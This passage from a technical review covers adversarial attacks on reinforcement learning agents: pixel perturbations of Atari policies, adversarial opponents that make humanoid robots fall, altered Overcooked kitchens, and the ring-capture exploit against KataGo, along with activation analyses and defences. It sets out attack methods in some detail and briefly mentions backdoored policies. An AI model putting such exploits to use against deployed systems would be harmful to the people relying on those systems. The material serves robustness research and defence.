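The same paper maps each policy's sensitivity by setting one pixel at a time to zero. If the policy then prefers a different action, the map records how much lower that action's value is than the original choice's, according to the original value estimates. To measure how widely the sensitivity is spread, Korkmaz divides the sum of the map's absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels are equally sensitive and the rest are not sensitive, this ratio is √n, so its square can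 be read as the effective number of sensitive pixels.

| Game | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The adversarially trained policies depended on far fewer pixels, but not always on sensible ones. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive to the part of the screen where the chicken crosses, while the adversarially trained policy's sensitivity map was a regular grid. In RoadRunner, however, the ordinary policy was sensitive to an area the character cannot enter. Another kind of map, based on changes in all the action probabilities, showed almost no difference between the policies in this measure of spread, so the contrast depends partly on the choice of map.

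Greater sensitivity to gradual variation should make a policy vulnerable to changes in lighting. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested ordinary image changes that don't depend on the policy's weights. In one comparison, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, made an adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected an ordinarily trained one.

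Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces the more robust policies is too general. In the paper's main comparison, on BankHeist and Pong, the changes were strong enough to ruin nearly every policy, whether ordinary or adversarially trained. The clearest exception favoured adversarial training. When the frames in BankHeist were blurred, the ordinary policy lost 98 per cent of its score and the policy trained with the penalty lost only 0.3 per cent. This would make sense if the penalty had taught the policy to rely less on fine detail, although a policy trained with a different defence, RADIAL, also collapsed.

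### Rival explanations

Some of the vulnerability is unrelated to what a network represents. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes an agent that has no network, only a table with the best action for each square of a small grid. An adversary who could misreport the agent's position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also used past observations almost eliminated the problem, because it did not have to rely on the latest report alone.

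For policies that take images as input, one alternative explanation to non-robust features is the large number of inputs. The Atari networks of Huang and colleagues received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose that the difference between two actions' scores is a weighted sum of these numbers and that every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes each input by 0.001 in the most harmful direction, the difference shifts by 2.8. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the typical shift is only about 0.017. This would explain why invisible perturbations work and random noise of the same size does not, even if the perturbations do not resemble any useful feature.

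The robot experiments give little sign that policies with few inputs are harder to attack, though they should be if this explanation is right. Ant receives 111 numbers and another robot, HalfCheetah, receives 17. With the same limit on the change to each number, learned adversaries reduced Ant's score from 5,687 to −872 and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to −660. Even Hopper, with 11 inputs and half that limit, fell from 3,167 to 636. So an attacker does not need thousands of inputs, but these changes were much larger relative to the inputs than the ones that work on images. Having many inputs may still be what makes invisible attacks possible.

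The other alternative is that training images vary too little. Atari frames always have the same brightness and alignment, so training doesn't discourage a policy from depending on them. This would explain why, in another of Korkmaz's 2023 results, moving the whole frame by one or two pixels lowered ordinary policies' scores by 62 to 100 per cent in five games. It also fits the diversity hypothesis, which holds that narrow training produces unreadable features. The games share a screen format and the agents share a network design, so similar arbitrary sensitivities could arise in several games without being useful in any of them.

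Researchers could test these explanations against each other by training the same kind of network on different numbers of Procgen levels and at different image resolutions. They would then measure the smallest change per pixel that alters the policy's action. If the number of inputs is the main cause, this change should get smaller as the resolution increases, however many levels the policy trained on. If the lack of variety is the main cause, it should get larger as the number of levels increases.

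Testing for non-robust features requires a different experiment, similar to one that Ilyas and colleagues ran on classifiers. Researchers would perturb recorded frames so that a trained policy selects the wrong action, label each frame with that action, and train a new network to copy the labels. The labels would look wrong to a person, so if the new network still played the unperturbed game better than chance, the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to choose good actions. If it did not, the policy's sensitivity to the perturbations would probably be an accident of training.

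### Robustness to changes in the scene

More recent work has moved towards attacks that someone could carry out physically. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied PPO agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Their attacker may make up to three changes to the kitchen before the game starts, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, but does not alter the observations directly. The attack uses the policy's gradient to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. The table gives average scores over six kitchens.

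| Training | Normal kitchen | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a defence against perturbed observations | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Supervised stage, then varied starting kitchens | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The agent in the last row was first trained with supervised learning to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one. Without this stage, an agent completely disabled by an attack may never receive the reward it needs to learn from.

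Ordinary agents lost 88 per cent of their score when objects were placed at random, so most of the damage did not require an adversary. A defence designed for small changes in the observations helped only a little and made the agents worse in normal kitchens. Varied training helped much more, as expected if the agents failed because their training lacked variety. But the attack method used in the test also produced half of the altered kitchens used in training, so some of the improvement may be specific to that attack. Even the best agents lost about 60 per cent of their score to three well-chosen objects.

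## Adversarial opponents and the activations they cause

An attacker who has no access to a policy's observations can still influence them by moving. In the three main games Gleave and colleagues studied, two simulated humanoid robots compete, and each observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins if it is still standing after the other falls.

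A team at OpenAI had trained the victims for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps by self-play, in which a policy learns by playing against older versions of its opponent. Since the opponents were always trying to win, we might expect self-play to produce policies that are hard to exploit.

### Turning the victim into part of the environment

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If both players are learning, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Freezing the victim's weights removes this difficulty. If a is the adversary's action and b is the victim's, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

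P′(s′ | s, a) = E[ P(s′ | s, a, b) ], with b drawn from the victim's policy π(· | s)

The victim is now part of the environment, like gravity or friction, so the adversary can use any single-agent algorithm. It doesn't need to know P′, because it can learn by playing. If the victim has memory, as it did in Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, the state s must also include that memory, which the adversary can't see.

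Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The table gives win rates against one victim in each game, taken from Gleave and colleagues' slides.

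| Game | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games the adversary never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the victim often falls over without being touched. In Sumo Humans an adversary that fell would lose at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three sumo victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the other two coped better. The researchers had changed the rules of sumo. Originally, a game ended in a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it, which would have made this attack much less rewarding.

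Self-play had apparently settled into a local equilibrium, where neither player could improve by small changes. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said starting the adversarial training from a normal opponent, instead of a randomly initialised one, did not make that opponent any better. A policy that had not already learned to play properly found the exploit more easily. Gleave also expected programs that look ahead to be much harder to fool. Researchers later tested this on Go programs.

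### Blinding the victim

To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim by replacing its observation of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, without changing the policy's weights. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, compared with 14 per cent for the ordinary runner. Against a normal blocker, masking made the runner worse, as expected, raising the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent.

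Masking the opponent's position is a causal intervention on the victim's input, and it shows that the adversary wins through what the victim observes rather than by getting in its way. The victim's regret is also large, since the same network can nearly always beat this adversary when it ignores the adversary's position. However, masking removes all information about that position at once, so it does not identify which joints matter or what the network computes from them.

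The win rates also form a cycle. The ordinary runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary, which beats the ordinary runner. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that self-play assumes such cycles don't occur, so a policy that beats a stronger opponent should also beat a weaker one. This assumption seems reasonable for a penalty shootout, since professional footballers reliably beat amateurs.

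### A density model of normal activations

Gleave and colleagues then recorded the victims' activations at each timestep in two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and joined them into a list **a** of 128 numbers. They recorded only feed-forward layers, so the analysis leaves out the internal memory of the recurrent victims.

They first let a victim play a normal opponent for 20,000 timesteps and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to its activations. This model describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and shape:

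p(**a**) = Σ w(k) N(**a**; **μ**(k), C(k)), with the sum over k = 1 to 20

N(**a**; **μ**, C) = exp( −½ (**a** − **μ**)ᵀ C⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**) ) / √( (2π)¹²⁸ det C )

Here **μ**(k) is the centre of cloud k, the covariance matrix C(k) describes its width in every direction, and the weights w(k) add up to 1. The researchers chose 20 clouds because 20 usually fit held-out data best.

For example, suppose there were only one activation and two equally weighted clouds, centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 0.5 would have a density of about 0.18, or a log-likelihood of −1.7. An activation of 8 would have a density of about 0.00007, or a log-likelihood of −9.6, so it would be very unusual for normal play.

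The researchers computed the log-likelihood of the victim's activations when it played other opponents. The adversary caused the least likely activations, and an opponent that moved at random caused only slightly more likely ones. Other normal opponents caused activations almost as likely as held-out data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those caused by the random opponent.

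In the interview, Gleave instead said the random opponent's activations were much more likely than the adversary's. The size of this difference affects what the analysis can explain, and the paper's description is probably more reliable than a spoken summary.

The researchers also used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. They plotted activations from 5,000 timesteps of play against each opponent. The adversary's points were clearly separate from the normal opponent's and more widely scattered than the random opponent's. The separation agrees with the density model. The scatter is weaker evidence, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances and the researchers picked the clearest of eight settings by eye.

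### Do unusual activations explain defeat?

The adversary probably doesn't win just by pushing the victim's activations outside their normal range. Random opponents caused activations almost as unlikely, but they hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo Humans.

A defender of the explanation could reply that the direction of the change in activations matters more than how unlikely it is. This is more plausible than replying that the small remaining difference in likelihood matters, though that is also possible. Suppose a victim has two activations that normally stay near 0, and only the first affects its balance. Pushing either of them to 6 is equally unlikely under the density model, but only pushing the first makes the victim fall. The density model misses this difference because it measures how rare a pattern is, not how later layers use it.

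Some of the unlikely activations may be a result of the victim's failure rather than its cause. A victim observes its own joints as well as its opponent's, so once it starts to fall, its own posture will cause unusual activations. Analysing only the timesteps before the first stumble would help to settle this.

*SUB-PLAY* (2024) later repeated the observation in a different setting, where the victims are teams of predators that chase prey and the attacker controls the prey with only partial information about the game. The attack reduced the predators' performance to between 52 and 59 per cent of normal, depending on what the attacker could observe. A t-SNE plot again showed that the victims' activations were clearly different against adversarial and normal prey. But the adversarial prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed, while the normal prey moved at a fixed speed and changed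 direction only after collisions, at random. The predators would therefore observe very different positions even if the adversarial prey were exploiting no flaw in the predators' policy.

A policy's weights can contain a weakness that doesn't affect its activations until something triggers it, so normal activations are not a sign of safety. *UNIDOOR* (2025), which plants backdoors in policies, compared backdoored and clean policies while the trigger was absent and found their activations indistinguishable in t-SNE plots.

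Comparisons with random behaviour are also important in cooperative games, where an attacker may take over one member of a team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack of this kind for not showing whether the adversary had misled its teammates or they had lost an ally. In its own experiments, making one agent act randomly was enough to severely increase the failure rate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead restricts the adversary, which minimises the victim's reward but must also be a best response to some other policy. This restriction should rule out plain sabotage.

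Gleave offered a more specific explanation in the interview. During self-play, a kicker might learn that the direction the goalkeeper is facing predicts which way it will dive, and so learn to step the other way. A goalkeeper in a strange position could push this feature far beyond its normal range, turning a useful small step into a large one that makes the kicker lose its balance. He called this his best guess and said he didn't think anyone understood the mechanism well.

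Researchers could test this guess by looking for a direction in the kicker's activations that tracks the goalkeeper's posture, then stopping the activation along it from exceeding its highest level in normal play. If the guess is right, the kicker should stay upright against the adversary and still respond to normal goalkeepers. Limiting random directions in the same way should not help. Researchers could also raise the activation along this direction during a game against a normal goalkeeper, which should make the kicker fall. The most convincing result would be to use this direction to design a new posture that defeats the kicker, without training an adversary.

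Gleave and colleagues ran none of these tests. Their density model could still help detect attacks, as they suggest, because detection requires only unusual activations, not an explanation of the failure.

### How many numbers the adversary controls

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of its observation. They compared humanoid sumo, where the victim observes 24 numbers describing the opponent's joint positions, with sumo between four-legged "ants", where it observes 15. The adversary won far less often against the ants.

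But ants are also harder to knock over. Gleave acknowledged in the interview that their four legs and low centre of mass let them stay up without constantly correcting their balance. Filan suggested pitting an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would keep the victim's body the same and reduce the number of dimensions the adversary controls.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number of dimensions. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching. The attack failed in the original game. The researchers then added a channel that lets each player send one of 50 meaningless messages to the other at each step. This adds 50 numbers to the observation but doesn't affect movement or reward. The attack succeeded with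 50 or 100 possible messages, but not with 10.

This is much better evidence that the number of dimensions matters, although a channel full of irrelevant numbers is not the same as a more complicated body. The number of dimensions is also not the only factor, because with the channel in place, the attack was strong when the adversary played the defender but weak when it played the aggressor. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the aggressor, unlike the defender, needs to watch its opponent to find the target. A victim may be most vulnerable when it has to rely on information that its opponent controls.

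Adversarial attacks can also succeed when a policy's observations have few dimensions. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested three robot policies with low-dimensional observations, and each did much worse against at least one of the adversaries trained against it. The average return fell by up to 126 per cent. Some adversaries harmed a robot's performance more than the adversaries trained against that robot did, so the policies probably shared some weaknesses.

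The size of the game may matter separately. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies attackers that remove some of the victim's available actions. In variants of a simple poker game, carefully chosen removals were 2.2 times as harmful as random ones when the game had 50 states and 4.8 times as harmful when it had 5,531. This suggests that tests that use random removals may underestimate an adversary more as games get bigger.

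### Fine-tuning and the next adversary

Gleave and colleagues trained the victim in You Shall Not Pass, a runner, against the adversary that beat it, and the adversary's win rate fell from 86 per cent to around 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. When half of its training games were against a normal blocker, the runner kept most of its skill, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from just under half to 57 per cent.

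The researchers then repeated the attack on the fine-tuned victim. A new adversary won 88 per cent of games against it, and 76 per cent against the original victim, which it had never met in training. The new adversary used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that fine-tuning made the victim meaningfully more robust, because the adversary now needed physical contact. That is reasonable, but the win rate was no lower than before. Someone who tested the fine-tuned victim only against the old adversary would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

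Czempin and Gleave trained victims against a population of opponents. In Laser Tag, a two-player grid game where players score by hitting each other with a beam, they used up to 80 opponents. An attacker needed nearly twice as many timesteps to find a winning adversary as it did against a victim trained by self-play. But the defence took about 80 times as much computation, and attackers that kept training still won on average. In Simple Push, just two opponents made the victim much more robust, perhaps because there are only a few sensible strategies.

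In *SUB-PLAY*, five rounds of retraining the predators against new adversaries did not stop the attack. Choosing at random from a set of policies helped somewhat if the attacker could train against only a third of them, but hardly at all if it could train against them all.

### Attackers that read the victim's activations

All of these adversaries treated the victim as a black box. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the adversary access to the victim's internals. They trained 20 victims in a football simulator where each player controls a team of 11. At every step, some adversaries received the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, some received the activations in its last hidden layer, and some received both.

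All three kinds did better than ordinary adversaries. Those that received the activations did best, playing as well after 5 million timesteps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million. The victim computes its action probabilities and value from these activations, so the activations contain at least as much information as those outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this favours defenders, who normally have access to their own policy's internals when attackers don't.

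However, the adversary may have benefited mainly from knowing what the victim was about to do, which would help against any opponent, even one with no particular weakness. Comparing the adversaries after removing their access to the activations would show how much they had learned about lasting flaws. The researchers also didn't interpret the activations. Their result shows that a victim's activations contain information an attacker can use, but the adversary's network used it without any person having to understand the weakness.

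Readable explanations can also help attackers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that use an explanation method to find the moments that contributed most to a victim's past wins, then force it to act badly at those moments. More faithful explanations led to more effective attacks. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models try to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing policies from their behaviour alone. Counter-policies based on the reconstructed code had a measurable advantage, especially for weaker models that otherwise failed to design effective ones. But the hidden policies are programs, so each has a readable rule to reconstruct. There may be no such rule behind a neural network's behaviour, such as falling over when its opponent lies down.

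## The cyclic-group weakness in Go programs

The simulated robots in the last section were not especially good at their games, so their defeats might only show that weak policies are easy to exploit. The best Go programs play far better than any person, so they are a better test of whether strong policies can be exploited too. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, often rates a ring-shaped group of stones as safe when its opponent is about to capture the group, and even a human player can exploit this weakness.

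### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two adjacent stones have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

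A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed ring. In the attack on KataGo, the opponent fills the ring's liberties with stones both inside and outside it. The ring's owner can usually defend easily by capturing the inside stones first, because they have few liberties of their own.

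### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo uses an actor-critic network, whose value output estimates the chance of winning. Its tree search tries promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Without search, the 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

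In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies during its own search.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all of its 1,000 games. They trained again against the patched program, and the new adversary learned to capture rings. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

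| KataGo's search per move | Adversary wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. The search relies on the network's estimates, so if the network rates the ring as safe in every position examined, the search has to reach the capture itself to expose the mistake. The adversary started to win consistently against KataGo with search only after it learned, late in training, to make captures unavoidable several moves before they happened.

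In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring of KataGo stones that had formed around that group. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for a long time, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

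The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It lost to an amateur on the research team and ranked at about novice level on a public server. Its wins therefore depend on a specific flaw in KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have used the strategy against several more programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but it had trained only against KataGo and predicted both programs' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

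### Completing and breaking the ring

To find out where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other had a gap in it. They used three pairs:

- In a position built by hand, they swapped the colours of two adjacent stones. The ring was doomed.
- In a position from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, they changed the colour of one stone. This ring was doomed too.
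- In a position based on one of the adversary's games, they moved one stone by one point. This ring was safe.

The changes hardly affected the real state of the game, leaving the best move, the number of liberties and whether each group could survive the same. But in the first two pairs, completing the ring greatly changed many KataGo networks' evaluation of the position. This is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, rather than some other feature of the adversary's complicated positions.

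The researchers also compared nine versions of the network from different stages of KataGo's training, all without search. The last two had trained on some ring positions as a defence against the attack. For each layer l, the researchers measured how far a version's activations **a** differed from those of the 2022 network, **a**₀, on the same position:

d(l) = max |**a**(l) − **a**₀(l)| / max |**a**₀(l)|

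Each maximum is over all the activations in the layer. For example, if the largest activation in the 2022 network is 20 and the largest difference is 5, then d is 0.25. Activations grow from layer to layer, so without dividing by the largest activation, later layers would seem to differ more.

The versions differed little up to about layer 11. The most recent version then began to diverge, clearly from around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged each channel over the whole board before comparing the versions, both versions that had trained on rings diverged after layer 21. The versions without this training stayed much closer to the 2022 network, so ordinary training does not explain the divergence. However, the comparison used only one position, and repeating it on positions without rings would show whether the divergence was specific to positions with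 rings.

The researchers then looked at the 256 individual channels in layer 26. Two of them, which they labelled M4 and K15 after their places in the plot, stood out because they differed across the whole board between the 2022 network and the most recent version. The same two stood out when the researchers compared a complete ring with a broken one in the 2022 network. They also differed for the safe ring, but less strongly.

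As a control, the researchers took a position where the ring was already broken and moved a stone without affecting the ring or the state of the game. M4 and K15 showed no unusual difference, so they do not respond to just any small change.

Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause, because the differences between versions begin in earlier layers. They describe them as the channels the problem affects most, and as a good place for further study.

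The channels may simply carry the network's overall estimate of who is winning, rather than anything specific to rings. That would explain why they change across the whole board and why, as the researchers noticed, their sign depends on whose turn it is. It would also explain the weaker difference for the safe ring, if completing that ring changed the estimate less. To test this, researchers could use pairs of positions without rings, where an ordinary group is safe in one and doomed in the other. If M4 and K15 differed as much in these pairs, they would be tracking the result of the misjudgement and not the ring.

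The study also included no causal intervention. Researchers could copy the two channels' activations from a position with a broken ring into the same position with the ring complete. If the network then evaluated the complete ring correctly, that result would show that the error passes through these channels, though it could still originate earlier in the network.

### Counting liberties around a ring

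Wang and colleagues report a suggestion from David Wu, who created KataGo, that the error arises because information travels through the network as if around the ring, and the network cannot detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. It would therefore count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Suppose that each stone in a row passes a running total to the next stone, one step per layer, and that each stone adds its own liberties:

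m(i, t + 1) = m(i − 1, t) + ℓ(i)

Here m(i, t) is the total at stone i after t steps, and ℓ(i) is the number of liberties that stone i adds. In a straight row, the total stops at the last stone, after counting each liberty once. A ring has no last stone, so the total keeps growing as the same liberties are counted again. If the ring has 12 stones and three liberties, the total is 3 after 12 steps, 6 after 24 and 9 after 36. A real network would not follow this procedure exactly, but it could plausibly learn a similar method, because a convolutional layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points. The method would nearly always work, because large rings are very rare in normal play.

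The paired positions support part of this hypothesis, since breaking the ring corrects the evaluation without changing the liberties. But they would support any explanation in which closing the ring causes the error, so they do not show that the network counts anything twice.

KataGo's inputs make a miscount of liberties less likely. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program, the network receives channels that mark stones with one, two or three liberties. As the adversary closes in, these channels should mark the ring as nearly out of liberties, yet the estimate often stays high until the last moment. The network may be miscounting earlier, when the group has more liberties, or it may be misjudging something other than liberties.

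Wu has suggested that the network may also count the same eye more than once as information goes around the ring. This would better explain the network's extreme confidence, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties may still be in danger.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another way to misjudge eyes. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning that it will not protect the group. This rule can fail for rings, where two eyes that look false may both be real. A network that followed the rule would rate some safe rings as dead. The attack depends on the opposite error, in which KataGo rates doomed rings as safe, so the rule may help explain why rings are confusing in general but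 does not explain this attack.

### Networks that see the whole board

If the problem comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that can connect distant points directly should do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and connects them through attention layers.

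They trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. At that setting, it lost 78 per cent of its games to a version of the original adversary trained further against it. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

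The transformer also failed a test like the one with paired positions. Black was winning on an 11 by 11 board with a ring, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only a 1.7 per cent chance. At 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the position with the ring correctly.

These results show that the weakness can occur without convolutional layers, so the way those layers pass information can't be its only cause. But a transformer might still learn to count along chains of stones if that works in nearly every game. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

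In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results by alternating convolutional and attention layers. Starting from 24 positions in the adversary's games where a ring had already formed, the adversary won 70.4 per cent of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the hybrid. They did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, though, and the transformer also did well until someone trained an adversary against it.

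They also measured how well each network predicted the final owner of the ring's points, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that always predicted 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. So the convolutional network usually predicted the wrong owner with high confidence, and the hybrid was still no better than always predicting 0.

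Both of these networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from reward or self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause of the weakness, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. But the convolutional network made the same kind of mistake without self-play. Large rings almost never occur in either human games or self-play, and this seems the more likely cause. It would also fit the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will not learn a general way of judging rings from data that hardly contain any.

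### Training on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions. Wu had chosen the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games when KataGo used search.

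Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but with a slightly different method. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent. The defence had changed which rings KataGo misjudged, but had not made it able to evaluate rings in general.

Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern after more of this training. Against a network from December 2023, one new ring attack won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the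 attacks' win rates had fallen to 3 and 0 per cent. A new attack with a larger, elongated ring then won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

The second defence was to train against a series of adversaries instead of hand-picked positions. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games, then trained a new adversary against the improved network. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, and the final network also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

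The table compares the main attacks, using Tseng and colleagues' estimates of training compute. The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

| KataGo version | Visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's compute relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
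| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, against the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer is high because the transformer took little compute to train, while the attack started from an adversary that had already taken a lot. The adversary's additional training took 409 GPU-days (days of work on one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer.

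The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had succeeded against far more search. Attacks on the defended networks also needed more compute to reach a given win rate. But training on hand-picked positions failed, so showing KataGo a few examples of rings was not enough. Nine rounds of training against varied attacks also failed to teach it a general rule.

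More rounds might work, but they would take a lot of compute. Training the adversaries across the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the defended networks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute.

They conclude that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from how the programs play. Closing a ring changes KataGo's activations and its evaluation, so the network is sensitive to rings, but it lacks a reliable way to judge whether they are safe.

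### How the flaw came to light

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. They discovered it only after their adversary had learned to use it. When they later examined the activations, they knew from the attack to compare complete rings with broken ones, and the networks that had trained on rings existed only because of the attack.

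No later work seems to have explained the error at the level of circuits. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) analyses KataGo's value estimates in terms of interactions between stones, but it does not study rings, and most of the interactions it extracted involve many stones. Wu says in the interview that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

People can use the attack without such an explanation. Pelrine reproduced several of the later attacks after studying the adversaries' games. With the large ring attack, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Another ring attack took him more than 20 attempts, even though the network had only 512 visits.

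According to Wu, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions that it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can vary in size, liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups, and some combinations will always be missing from the training data. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that the KataGo project began to release that month, so it is unclear how easily a new adversary could beat the current version.

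In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play badly (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said that researchers had discovered the method by pitting a very weak program against a strong one, and that people could win with it even after giving the program nine handicap stones. This sounds like the ring attack, but the report does not mention rings or identify the vulnerable versions of the programs.

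## Predicting and defending against attacks from internal evidence

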